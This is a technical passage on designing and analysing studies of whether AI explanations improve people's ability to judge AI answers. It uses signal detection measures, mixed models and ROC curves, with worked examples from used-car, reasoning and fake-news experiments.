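A researcher can ask evaluators for their own answers before showing them the AI's. The researcher can then distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. Measures such as RAIR and RSR require these initial answers.

Asking people to answer at each stage can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's prediction. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0%, then 49.8%, then 48.8%. A study that showed the prediction and explanation together would have found a gain of about 12 points, and researchers might have credited some of it to the explanation. But the explanation always came last, and people who had already answered the same puzzle twice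 may have been reluctant to change their answer again. The design may therefore understate what explanations do when they appear with the prediction.

Asking for a first judgment changes the task, because people may defend an answer they have committed to or think harder about the problem. In normal use, people often see the AI's answer from the start, as they did in the used-car experiment. A researcher who only needs H and F can leave the first judgment out. To find out whether asking for a first judgment matters, the researcher can ask only a random half of the participants for one and compare the two halves.

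After many trials, the AI also influences participants' first judgments. In the diagnosis experiment, the longer participants used the dengue-heavy tool, the more likely they were to choose dengue before seeing its advice on a case. A researcher who needs answers unaffected by the AI should collect them all before showing any AI output, or use a separate group that never sees the AI.

### Collect graded confidence

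Graded responses capture changes in confidence that an accept or reject verdict misses. For example, an evaluator might go from being certain that an answer is wrong to thinking it is probably wrong, and still reject it. Graded responses also show how H and F would vary if the evaluator demanded more or less support before accepting an answer, which researchers need for an ROC curve.

Cai and colleagues asked judges to choose among "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" and "definitely correct". The first two count as rejection and the last two as acceptance. A scale with an even number of steps works well because it has no midpoint for the researcher to interpret. Researchers can also ask for a verdict and then for confidence in it. Mishra and colleagues did this with five confidence levels after each decision, which gives ten steps from confident rejection to confident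 acceptance.

Evaluators should rate their confidence for each answer, because a single rating at the end of the study mixes correct and wrong answers, much as pooled accuracy does. Confidence can also rise without accuracy improving. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, while accuracy stayed about the same.

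### Randomise, and count items as well as people

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people who see explanations are systematically better at the task than those who don't. The order of the answers should vary too, because people get tired and learn as they go. AI judges may favour an option because of its position in a list, so Cai and colleagues shuffled their four responses.

Verdicts are not independent, and the analysis has to account for this. Some people accept more answers than others, and nearly everyone accepts certain wrong answers. If four verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 times what it would be if they were independent. In the used-car experiment, the 480 verdicts on wrong advice would then carry about as much information as 370 independent ones.

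Variation between items can matter even more. In the used-car experiment, the 960 verdicts on wrong advice came from only 16 listings, each judged by about 60 people. Mishra and colleagues found that people rejected wrong advice 46.5% of the time when the photograph and specification verdicts conflicted and 31.2% when they matched. If all 960 verdicts were independent, this difference would be almost five standard errors from zero. But there were only eight listings of each kind, so a few unusual cars could have produced the difference, and it was not significant when the researchers compared listings instead of verdicts (p = 0.086).

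One common solution is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much evaluators and items vary. For a study of explanations, a suitable starting point is

log-odds of acceptance = b₀ + b₁ × correct + b₂ × explanation + b₃ × (correct × explanation) + evaluator + item

Here "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "explanation" is 1 when the evaluator sees an explanation. The last two terms account for some evaluators accepting more answers than others and some items being accepted more often. The effect of the explanation is b₂ on wrong answers and b₂ + b₃ on correct ones, so testing b₃ tests whether explanations change acceptance by different amounts for correct and wrong answers. In the used-car experiment, the estimate of b₃ was 0.14 with a standard error of 0.165. The 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.46, so explanations could have improved discrimination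 noticeably or reduced it slightly.

The statistical model should predict whether a participant accepts the AI's answer, not whether the participant's verdict is right. Mishra and colleagues predicted correctness in their main model and found almost no variation between participants. Participants could still have differed in how willing they were to accept advice. A more trusting person makes more correct judgments when the advice is right and more mistakes when it is wrong, and these differences partly cancel in a model of correctness.

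The explanation's effect may also vary from item to item, since some explanations contain a giveaway mistake and others don't. If there are enough items, the model should allow for this too. More verdicts on the same items cannot replace new items. Cai and colleagues' 14 judges gave 1,344 verdicts on wrong answers in each single-text condition, but these covered only 96 answers. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the items, so the intervals reflect how much the result might change with new questions, but not with new judges.

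### A checklist for published studies

A reader can check most of these points from the methods section and the main results table:

- Did evaluators judge the same answers with and without explanations, or at least answers from the same model?
- Does the paper report H and F for each condition, along with the share of correct answers?
- How many verdicts on wrong answers were there per condition, and how many different wrong answers did they come from?
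- If the paper reports no significant change on wrong answers, does the confidence interval rule out a harmful one?
- Did the researchers test directly whether the effect differed between correct and wrong answers?
- What did evaluators know about the AI's accuracy, and how close was the mix of answers to what they would meet in use?
- Could evaluators have guessed which answers were wrong from something other than the explanation, such as one verdict being wrong more often?
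- Was there an empty control text, and did it match the real explanations in length, readability and stated confidence?
- Did evaluators answer before they saw the AI's answer, and might that have changed how they used it?
- Does the analysis allow for variation between both evaluators and items?

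## Computing sensitivity and criterion from accept and reject verdicts

After measuring H and F in each condition, researchers need to work out how much of any change comes from better discrimination and how much from readier acceptance. The gap H − F gives a first estimate, but it can change when only the evaluator's leniency has changed. Under the standard model of signal detection theory, an evaluator with H = 69% and F = 31% could become far more lenient, reach H = 93% and F = 69%, and still tell right answers from wrong ones equally well. The gap would shrink from 38 points to 24, but sensitivity, d', would stay the same and only the criterion, c, would change.

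### The model behind the formulas

The model represents the evaluator's impression of how likely an answer is to be correct as a single number. It assumes that these numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for wrong answers, and a second normal distribution with the same spread but a higher average for correct answers. The evaluator accepts an answer when its number exceeds a threshold, k.

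Nobody can observe these impressions, and their units are arbitrary. An analyst can therefore place the average for wrong answers at 0 and use the standard deviation as the unit. The average for correct answers then lies at d', so d' is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The two rates follow from the threshold:

F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d' − k)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z is the inverse of Φ, so z(p) is the point with a share p of the distribution below it. Half the distribution lies below its average, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets compute z with NORM.S.INV, and the statistics language R with qnorm.

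Applying z to both equations gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the distance from the threshold to the point halfway between the two averages, which lies at d'/2. Since k = −z(F), the distance is

c = k − d'/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

At c = 0, the evaluator rejects correct answers as often as it accepts wrong ones. The evaluator accepts answers more readily when c is negative and requires more support when c is positive. The formulas classify the invented explanations from the first section as follows.

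| Condition | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Explanation A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Explanation B | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| Explanation C | 58% | 28% | 0.78 | +0.19 |

Only A changes d' appreciably, while B and C mainly move c.

The model has two parameters, sensitivity and criterion, so it fits any single pair of H and F perfectly. Testing its assumption of equal spread therefore requires confidence ratings or several pairs of rates.

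### The used-car rates

In the used-car experiment, H was 69.9% and F was 60.0% without explanations, against 74.6% and 62.3% with them.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| With explanations | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.35 | −0.49 |

Both values of d' are low. With d' = 0.27, the two curves almost coincide, and a randomly drawn correct recommendation would make a stronger impression than a randomly drawn wrong one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With d' = 0.35, the figure is 60%.

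With explanations, d' rose by 0.08 and c fell by 0.10. Taken at face value, these changes mean that people distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better and accepted answers more readily. Whether to believe either change depends on the standard errors.

### Standard errors

The uncertainty in d' comes from the uncertainty in H and F. For small errors, the function z magnifies an error in a rate r by 1/φ(z(r)), where φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. The curve is low in its tails, so an error of one point matters more when a rate is near 0 or 1. For a rate based on n independent verdicts, dividing its standard error by φ gives the standard error of z:

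SE of z(r) = √(r(1 − r)/n) / φ(z(r))

For F without explanations, the rate is 0.600 and n is 480, which gives a standard error of 0.022 for the rate. The height of the curve is 0.386, so the standard error of z(F) is 0.058. Because H and F come from different answers, their squared errors add:

SE of d' = √(SE of z(H)² + SE of z(F)²)

SE of c = half the SE of d'

The standard error of a difference between two separate groups is again the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives 0.096 for the change in d' and 0.048 for the change in c, and multiplying each by 1.96 gives the half-width of its 95% interval. The same calculation works for the experiment's other addition to the display, which was separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications.

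| Addition to the display | Change in d' (95% interval) | Change in c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +0.08 (−0.11 to +0.27) | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) |
| Separate verdicts | −0.01 (−0.20 to +0.18) | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.06) |
| Both, compared with neither | +0.07 (−0.20 to +0.34) | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) |

The interval for the effect of explanations on c barely excludes zero, which suggests that explanations made people readier to accept answers. The interval for d' ranges from a loss of about 40% of people's already low discrimination to a doubling of it, so explanations could have either hurt or helped. The evidence for a criterion shift is stronger for the separate verdicts, and strongest for the display with both additions.

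Most of the uncertainty comes from the verdicts on wrong advice. For the change in d' with explanations, the squared standard errors add up to 0.0092, and the two F terms account for 0.0067 of that, or 73%. Doubling the verdicts on correct advice would take 1,440 more per group and narrow the interval from ±0.19 to about ±0.175. Doubling the verdicts on wrong advice would take only 480 more per group and narrow it to ±0.15. The experiment would have needed about eleven times as many verdicts, with the same mix of correct and wrong advice, to detect a true change of 0.08 with 80% probability.

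The standard-error formula, proposed by Gourevitch and Galanter in 1967, is an approximation that works well for hundreds of verdicts and moderate rates. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, simulated experiments with 20 to 80 trials of each kind and found that the formula can badly overstate the variance. They recommend Miller's exact method, which weights the z for each possible number of acceptances by the probability of that number. The choice of method makes little difference to the used-car totals, but it matters for a d' computed from one evaluator's 20 verdicts.

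### Why averaging the rates first distorts d'

The used-car rates combine the verdicts of 120 people in each group. Pooling verdicts this way makes d' too low when evaluators differ in leniency. For example, if a lenient evaluator and a strict one each have a d' of exactly 1, the d' computed from their pooled verdicts is below 1.

| | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient evaluator (c = −1) | 93% | 69% | 1.00 |
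| Strict evaluator (c = +1) | 31% | 7% | 1.00 |
| Rates averaged over both | 62% | 38% | 0.62 |

Averaging the hit rates (H) and false-alarm rates (F) of two evaluators who have the same d' but different criteria underestimates their d'. The curve that links H and F at a fixed d' bends, so the midpoint between two points on it lies on the curve for a lower d'.

If the bias were the same in every condition, it would only make effects look smaller. But an explanation can change how much evaluators' criteria differ. Suppose an explanation leads both evaluators to adopt a criterion of 0. Each now has H = 69% and F = 31%, and still has a d' of 1. The d' computed from the averaged rates rises from 0.62 to 1.00. A researcher would report a large improvement in discrimination, although the two evaluators had only become equally strict.

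If evaluators' criteria are normally distributed with standard deviation s, pooling their verdicts divides d' by √(1 + s²), which makes it about 11% too low when s = 0.5. Differences between items have the same effect, because some answers look convincing to everyone whether or not they are right. The used-car values of 0.27 and 0.35 are therefore probably somewhat lower than the d' of a typical participant judging a typical listing.

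One remedy is to compute d' for each evaluator and average the results, which works when each evaluator has judged many answers of both kinds. In the used-car study, each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so F could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Even if every participant had an underlying F of 60%, about 16% of them would accept all four or none by chance. Those participants would have no finite d', because z is infinite at 0 and 100%.

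### Correcting rates of 0 and 1

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 in a small sample seldom means that the evaluator never errs. More trials would probably turn up an exception, so researchers replace the observed rate with a less extreme one before applying z. The log-linear correction adds one half to every cell of the table of verdicts:

corrected H = (correct answers accepted + 0.5) / (correct answers + 1)

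corrected F = (wrong answers accepted + 0.5) / (wrong answers + 1)

Researchers apply this correction to all evaluators, not only those with rates of 0 or 1. The main alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, changes only those extreme rates. It replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of answers used to compute the rate.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with the 1/(2N) rule by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of d', criterion and number of trials. The log-linear correction was less biased, and any errors it made were underestimates of d'. The 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate d'. Both did worst when the simulated observer said yes to nearly everything. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of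 0.56.

Suero and colleagues used the 1/(2N) rule anyway, citing Kadlec's objection that Hautus had simulated unrealistically lenient observers. That objection is weaker for evaluators of AI answers, who can be very lenient. In the used-car study, participants who could see that the photograph and specification verdicts matched accepted 80% of the correct advice and 75% of the wrong advice.

No correction can recover information that the study didn't collect, and when there are few wrong answers, the correction largely determines d'. For example, an evaluator might accept 16 of 20 correct answers both with and without explanations, but accept none of 20 wrong answers without explanations and one of 20 with them.

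| Correction | d' with 0 of 20 wrong answers accepted | d' with 1 of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 2.77 | 2.26 | −0.5 |
| 1/(2N) rule | 2.80 | 2.49 | −0.3 |
| Replacing 0 with 0.0001 | 4.56 | 2.49 | −2.1 |

A single verdict has lowered d' by 0.3, 0.5 or 2.1, depending on a choice that says nothing about the evaluator.

When the numbers of correct and wrong answers differ, the log-linear and 1/(2N) corrections can give a nonzero d' to a participant who showed no discrimination. A used-car participant accepted all 16 recommendations, of which 12 were correct and 4 were wrong. The log-linear correction changes the two acceptance rates from 100% to 96% for correct advice and 90% for wrong advice, which gives a d' of 0.49. The 1/(2N) rule gives 0.58. If an explanation persuades more people to accept everything, the average of the individual d' values can therefore rise even though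 nobody has become better at spotting errors. Adding amounts in proportion to the mix of correct and wrong advice avoids the problem in this case. With three quarters of the advice correct, that means adding 0.75 to each of the two cells for correct advice and 0.25 to each of the two for wrong advice. Both corrected rates are then 94%, and d' is 0.

In further simulations, Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found that the number of trials, the sample size, the variance in the sample and the difficulty of the task can all distort the estimate, as corrections can. A paper that reports d' for individual evaluators should therefore give the raw counts and name the correction. If another reasonable correction changes the conclusion, there were too few verdicts to support it.

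### The same calculation as a regression

Regression can estimate d' and c directly from the individual verdicts, without computing rates first. A probit regression models the probability of a yes through the function Φ, the same function that links impressions to verdicts in signal detection theory. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, follows work that DeCarlo published in 1998 and shows how the coefficients translate. For a study of explanations, the regression is

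probability of acceptance = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × correct + b₂ × explanation + b₃ × correct × explanation)

This model uses the same 0-or-1 variables as the log-odds model in the previous section but leaves out the evaluator and item terms for now. It gives these values for the used-car rates.

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 0.25 | z(F) without explanations |
| b₁ | 0.27 | d' without explanations |
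| b₂ | 0.06 | Change in z(F) with explanations |
| b₃ | 0.08 | Change in d' with explanations |

Testing b₃, the interaction, now directly tests the change in d'. The criterion takes one more step:

c without explanations = −(b₀ + b₁/2) = −0.39

change in c = −(b₂ + b₃/2) = −0.10

b₂ measures only the change on wrong answers. Reading it as the criterion shift with its sign reversed would suggest that explanations had no clear effect on leniency, because its 95% interval is about −0.10 to +0.22. Coding correct answers as +½ and wrong ones as −½ avoids this mistake. The coefficient on "explanation" then equals the change in c with its sign reversed, and b₃ keeps its meaning.

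Mishra and colleagues used log-odds instead of the probit function, which makes their coefficients larger by a factor of roughly 1.7 at these rates. Dividing by 1.7 turns their interaction of 0.143 (standard error 0.165) into about 0.08 (standard error about 0.10), almost exactly the change in d' computed by hand. For the separate verdicts, their interaction of −0.019 becomes −0.01, which also matches the hand calculation.

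So far the regression only repeats the earlier calculation, but it lets a researcher add back the terms for evaluators and items, known as random effects. Samara's model also has a term for how well each evaluator discriminates. Such a model works better with sparse data than separate calculations do. For example, an evaluator who accepted all four wrong answers gets an estimate partway between that extreme and the group average, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for a rate of 1.

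In the used-car data, leaving these terms out matters more for c than for d', because differences in participants' trust shift c but largely cancel out of d'. If criteria varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.25, the figure Samara uses in a planning simulation, then with 120 people per group the interval for the change in c would widen to about −0.21 to +0.01 and no longer exclude zero. The evidence that explanations made people readier to accept is therefore suggestive at best. When the same evaluators judge answers both with and without explanations, the model should also allow the effect of explanations to vary between evaluators, because some people will respond to them more strongly than others.

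A d' from a model with random effects describes a typical evaluator and item, so it is usually higher than a d' from pooled rates. Comparing one study's pooled value with another's model-based value can make the second group of evaluators look better only because the methods differ. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, an online tutorial, has step-by-step code for these models, from models of simple yes-or-no tasks to multilevel models of ratings.

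A researcher can still read too much into a regression result. In Samara's worked example, two simulated groups differ in d' by −0.14, with an interval of −0.80 to +0.49, and in c by 0.30, with an interval of −0.04 to +0.64. Samara concludes that the groups have similar sensitivity and different criteria, which is correct because the simulation gave them equal sensitivity and different criteria. But both intervals include zero, and the one for d' also includes large differences, so the same results from real evaluators would not establish either conclusion.

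### Converting between conventions

Studies of human oversight often treat the error as the signal, as Langer and colleagues do, so their hit rate is 1 − F and their false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), only the criterion changes sign:

d' (error as signal) = −z(F) + z(H) = d'

c (error as signal) = −[−z(F) − z(H)]/2 = −c

A researcher who used this convention for the used-car data would report criteria of +0.39 and +0.49 and say that participants had become more reluctant to report errors. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the criterion's sign again, so the two changes cancel out.

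Other sources measure the criterion from the average for noise (here, the wrong answers) instead of the midpoint. They report k = −z(F), which converts to c = k − d'/2. *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial from Claremont Graduate University, does this for two observers who both have a hit rate of 82%, with false-alarm rates of 24% and 40%. Their criteria are 0.71 and 0.25, which look strict, but measured from the midpoint they are −0.10 and −0.33, which are slightly lenient. The two measures can also change by different amounts. In the used-car data, k fell by 0.06 with explanations, while c fell by 0.10.

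Older texts sometimes define z from the upper tail of the normal curve, which reverses its sign, so they write d' as z(F) − z(H) and get the same value. A reader can identify a paper's convention by finding a condition in which evaluators accepted more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the wrong ones. If the correct answer is the signal and the criterion is measured from the midpoint, c must be negative in that condition. If the paper reports H and F, it is simpler to compute c from them and ignore the published value.

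## Checking the result with confidence ratings and ROC curves

To decide whether an explanation improved discrimination, a researcher needs to know which other pairs of H and F the evaluator could have produced without it. Those pairs form the ROC curve, which plots H (vertical axis) against F (horizontal axis). The evaluator moves along this curve by changing only the criterion. Discrimination has improved if the explanation moves the evaluator to a point above the curve, and hasn't changed if the new point is still on it. But accept-or-reject verdicts give only one point per condition, and many different curves pass through any one point.

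The shape of the curve doesn't matter when H rises and F falls. The invented explanation A raised H from 70% to 80% and cut F from 40% to 30%, and no rising curve passes through both points. When H and F rise together, the conclusion can depend on the curve's shape.

### Each measure assumes a shape

If we use the gap H − F as our measure, we assume that ROC curves are straight lines with a slope of 1, as Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. An evaluator who goes from F = 25% and H = 75% to F = 40% and H = 90% stays on one such line. The line can't continue past F = 50%, where the evaluator already accepts every correct answer. If we use sensitivity, d', we assume that the curve bends towards the top left corner and is symmetric about the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It is symmetric because d' is based on the assumption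 that impressions of correct and wrong answers have the same spread.

The gap between H and F can disagree with d' about the same data. In Cai and colleagues' test of AI judges, plain justifications raised average H from 76.7% to 87.4% and average F from 57.6% to 70.3%. The gap fell from 19.1 to 17.1 points, which suggests worse discrimination, but d' computed from the same averages rose from about 0.54 to 0.61, which suggests the opposite.

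The measures disagree because they assume different changes in H and F when an evaluator only becomes more lenient. The table starts from the rates without explanations and gives the H that each ROC curve shape predicts at F = 70.3% if discrimination stays the same. The last two rows use asymmetric curves, which arise when evaluators' impressions vary more for one kind of answer than for the other.

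| Assumed ROC curve | Predicted H | What the observed H of 87.4% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line with slope 1 (H − F) | 89.4% | Worse discrimination |
| Symmetric curve (d') | 85.8% | Better discrimination |
| Spread 1.25 times as large for correct answers | 84.2% | Better discrimination |
| Spread 0.8 times as large for correct answers | 87.6% | Almost no change |

These rates are only an illustration because they are averages over 14 judges, and a curve through averages may not describe any single judge. Cai and colleagues computed d' for each judge separately and found no clear change on average.

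A researcher can check whether the shape matters without knowing what it is. If stronger impressions are always better evidence that an answer is correct, the ROC curve gets flatter from left to right. To the right of a known point, it must then stay below the line from the bottom left corner through that point and above the line from that point to the top right corner. For the averages from Cai and colleagues, these limits at F = 70.3% are 83.7% and 93.6%. The observed 87.4% is between them, so the two points could lie on the same curve and don't show whether discrimination changed.

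In the used-car experiment, by contrast, the shape of the curve can't account for the small rise in discrimination. With explanations, people's F was 62.3%. At that F, the limits for H are 71.6% and 72.6%, and the observed H was higher, at 74.6%. Chance could still account for the rise, because the interval for the change in d' ran from −0.11 to +0.27.

### Building the curve from ratings

Confidence ratings supply the missing points on the ROC curve. Suppose an evaluator uses a four-step scale to rate 100 correct and 100 wrong answers without explanations, and comparable sets with explanations. Without explanations, the evaluator rates 44 of the correct answers "definitely correct", 24 "probably correct", 21 "probably incorrect" and 11 "definitely incorrect".

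The researcher treats each boundary on the scale as a possible cut-off for acceptance. If only "definitely correct" counts as acceptance, H is 44%. If "probably correct" also counts, H is 44 + 24 = 68%, the usual accept-or-reject rate. If everything except "definitely incorrect" counts, H is 89%. The same calculation for the wrong answers gives F.

| Ratings that count as acceptance | F, H without explanations | F, H with explanations |
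|---|---|---|
| "Definitely correct" only | 12%, 44% | 27%, 63% |
| "Probably correct" or higher | 34%, 68% | 58%, 83% |
| "Probably incorrect" or higher | 69%, 89% | 86%, 95% |

A researcher who had only the accept-or-reject verdicts in the middle row would conclude that explanations made evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both measures fall, H − F from 34 to 25 points and d' from 0.88 to 0.75.

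The full set of points instead suggests that the explanations made the evaluator more lenient without improving discrimination. With explanations, the middle point is at F = 58% and H = 83%. Without explanations, the evaluator has points at F = 34% and F = 69%, and a straight line between them passes through H = 82% at F = 58%, so the new point lies on or very near the old curve. All three points have also moved up and to the right, as happens when an evaluator becomes more lenient. If the explanations had improved discrimination, the new points would lie clearly above the old curve, for example at H = 92% for the same F.

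The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the height of the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, estimate it with the trapezoidal rule. The rule joins neighbouring points by straight lines, starting at (0, 0) and ending at (1, 1), and adds up the areas beneath them:

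AUC = sum of ½ × (H of this point + H of the next) × (F of the next − F of this point)

Without explanations, the four strips add up to 0.026 + 0.123 + 0.275 + 0.293 = 0.72. With explanations, the total is 0.70. This small fall is an artefact of joining the points with straight lines. Straight lines cut off some of the area under a bent curve, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note. More area is lost with explanations because the points cluster towards the top right and leave a long gap at the left, where the curve bends most. A scale with more steps reduces the problem, and fitting a smooth curve largely removes it.

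### Fitting a curve that can be asymmetric

The unequal-variance model keeps the two bell curves of the standard model but lets them differ in width. Impressions of wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while impressions of correct answers have an average of μ and a standard deviation of s. For an acceptance threshold k,

F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ((μ − k)/s)

Applying z to both equations and eliminating k gives

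z(H) = μ/s + (1/s) × z(F)

If a researcher plots z(H) against z(F), the points should therefore lie near a straight line with a slope of 1/s. A slope of 1 means equal spread, so d' is a sound measure. A slope below 1 means that evaluators' impressions of correct answers vary more than their impressions of wrong ones, and d' falls as evaluators become more lenient even if discrimination stays the same. This is why the invented evaluator's d' dropped from 0.88 to 0.75. With a slope above 1, d' rises with leniency, so an explanation that only made evaluators more lenient would seem to help them.

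The unequal-variance counterpart of d' divides the distance between the averages by a typical spread:

d_a = √2 × μ/√(1 + s²)

The index d_a equals d' when s = 1, and the area under the fitted curve is Φ(d_a/√2). Lines fitted to the invented evaluator's points give these values.

| | Slope | d_a | AUC from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| With explanations | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

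An ordinary least-squares line is enough to illustrate the method. In a real analysis, a researcher should fit the model to the counts by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods, because each point includes the ratings counted in the previous one. To test the effect of an explanation, the researcher can fit one version in which both conditions share μ and s but have their own thresholds, and another in which μ and s also differ. If the second version improves the fit no more than chance would, one curve can describe both conditions.

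Two curves with different slopes can cross, in which case one explanation style may be better for strict evaluators and another for lenient ones. A single area or d_a does not show this, so the researcher should compare H at the value of F that matters in practice. If explanations shift the points so far that the two sets hardly overlap, the comparison depends on parts of the curves without data, and the researcher needs more ratings in the gap.

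Pooling ratings from different people or items can create asymmetry where none exists. Trippas and colleagues give the example of a person who judges easy and hard arguments. Valid arguments lie 3 standard deviations above invalid ones when they are easy, and 1 when they are hard. Every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, so each curve is symmetric. But a model fitted to the pooled ratings gives a distance of 1.88 instead of the average of 2, and a standard deviation of 1.32 for the valid arguments. More data would not remove the error. The unequal-variance model therefore needs terms for evaluators and items, just as the probit regression did.

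### When the explanation changes how people use the scale

An explanation might lead people to choose "definitely" more often, whether they accept or reject. This widens the gap in average rating between correct and wrong answers even if people get no better at telling them apart, so average ratings are a poor outcome measure. The ROC curve is a better measure because the outer thresholds move towards the middle one but the points stay on the same curve. This requires a model with separate thresholds for each condition, and preferably for each person.

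The method fails if participants' ratings stop reflecting how likely they think the answer is to be correct. For example, participants who see an explanation may start rating how well it is written. This would lower the curve even if their accept-or-reject verdicts were as good as before. Asking for ratings may also change how people decide. Researchers can check for both problems by randomly assigning some participants to give only accept-or-reject verdicts and seeing whether their F and H fall on the curve from the ratings.

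Researchers can also trace the curve without ratings, by asking some groups to be strict and others to be lenient, or by changing the rewards for each kind of error. In a textbook passage quoted by Eichenbaum, Sauvage and colleagues (2008), Macmillan and Creelman note that this method yields statistically independent points, but they recommend ratings for most practical work because ratings take less time. Trippas and colleagues add that people tend to shift their criteria too little under such instructions, so the points are too close together to show the curve's shape. People may also judge more or less carefully when told to be strict.

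A forced-choice task does not depend on the evaluator's criterion for accepting an answer. The evaluator sees a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, each with its explanation, and picks the correct one. In theory, the share of right choices equals the area under the ROC curve, whatever the curve's shape. However, seeing two conflicting explanations side by side may help evaluators notice weaknesses in each, so the result may not carry over to evaluators who see one answer at a time.

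Like plain verdicts, confidence ratings and forced choice cannot distinguish an explanation that lowered the evaluator's criterion from one that made every answer seem better supported by the same amount.

### Belief bias in reasoning

Psychologists who study logical reasoning have argued for years over a question similar to the one about explanations. In their experiments, people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, if all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, it does not follow that roses are flowers, but many people accept the argument because they know the conclusion is true. Evans, Barston and Pollard reported in 1983 that when the conclusion was believable, people accepted 92% of valid arguments and 92% of invalid ones. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones.

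The gap between valid and invalid arguments was therefore 0 points for believable conclusions and 38 for unbelievable ones. Researchers repeatedly found gaps in this direction, and most theories of the effect held that people reason better when they doubt the conclusion. The difference in the 1983 rates is too large for the shape of the curve to explain, since d' is also 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones. But researchers kept measuring the gap in later studies, where the differences were often smaller, and few checked the assumption behind it.

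Dube, Rotello and Heit made that check in 2010, collecting confidence ratings in three experiments. The ROCs were curved, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve. They inferred that believability made people more willing to say "valid" but did not change how well they reasoned. They attributed the apparent difference in reasoning to the use of a measure that assumes a straight ROC.

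Klauer and Kellen disputed this in a 2011 reply. They reanalysed the new data along with older data and argued that the curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most earlier experiments. They also argued that an older model, which allows beliefs to affect reasoning, described the data better. If they are right about the curve's shape, a curve built from ratings can't simply replace one built from plain verdicts.

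Trippas and colleagues later combined 22 sets of rating data from 993 people, using a model that allows for differences between people, arguments and studies. Average discrimination was almost the same for believable conclusions (d_a = 0.62, 95% interval 0.46 to 0.78) and unbelievable ones (d_a = 0.67, 95% interval 0.52 to 0.83). This agrees with Dube and colleagues' main finding.

Dube and colleagues had found asymmetric curves and concluded that equal-variance measures such as d' were unsuitable. The meta-analysis does not support that claim, however. The ratio of the two standard deviations was 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, and both intervals included 1. When Trippas and colleagues deliberately ignored differences between people, the second ratio rose to 1.21 and its interval no longer included 1, so the earlier asymmetry could have come from pooling data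 across people. They conclude that, for this task, researchers can reanalyse plain verdicts with a probit regression that has terms for people and items. The one clear exception was a set of very easy arguments, where people made few errors.

They also tested symmetry without ratings. In an online experiment planned for 125 people, participants saw two, three or four arguments and picked either the only valid one or the only invalid one. If the curve is symmetric, both tasks should be equally hard. With two, three and four arguments, people found the valid one 64%, 43% and 38% of the time, and the invalid one 60%, 43% and 34% of the time. These differences are small enough to fit a symmetric curve, but the test doesn't show whether the curve is straight or bent.

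People also differed in ways the average did not show. In one large study, 111 participants had solved at least one of three trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Their d' was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who had solved none had values of 0.49 and 0.55. An explanation could similarly help careful evaluators and mislead hasty ones, with no change on average. A researcher who suspects this should measure the relevant trait before the trials and include it in the model.

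### Games that teach people to spot fake news

The second precedent concerns *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two browser games in which players learn common tricks of misinformation by using them. Researchers tested the games by having people rate true and fake news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Players trusted fake news less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the games worked. Some researchers left the ratings of true news out of the main analysis or did not report them.

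Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five papers. They treated each step of the rating scale as a cut-off, computed the area under each participant's ROC curve, and measured leniency with an index that runs from −1 (lenient) to +1 (strict). The table gives some of their results.

| Group | AUC before → after | Leniency index before → after |
|---|---|---|
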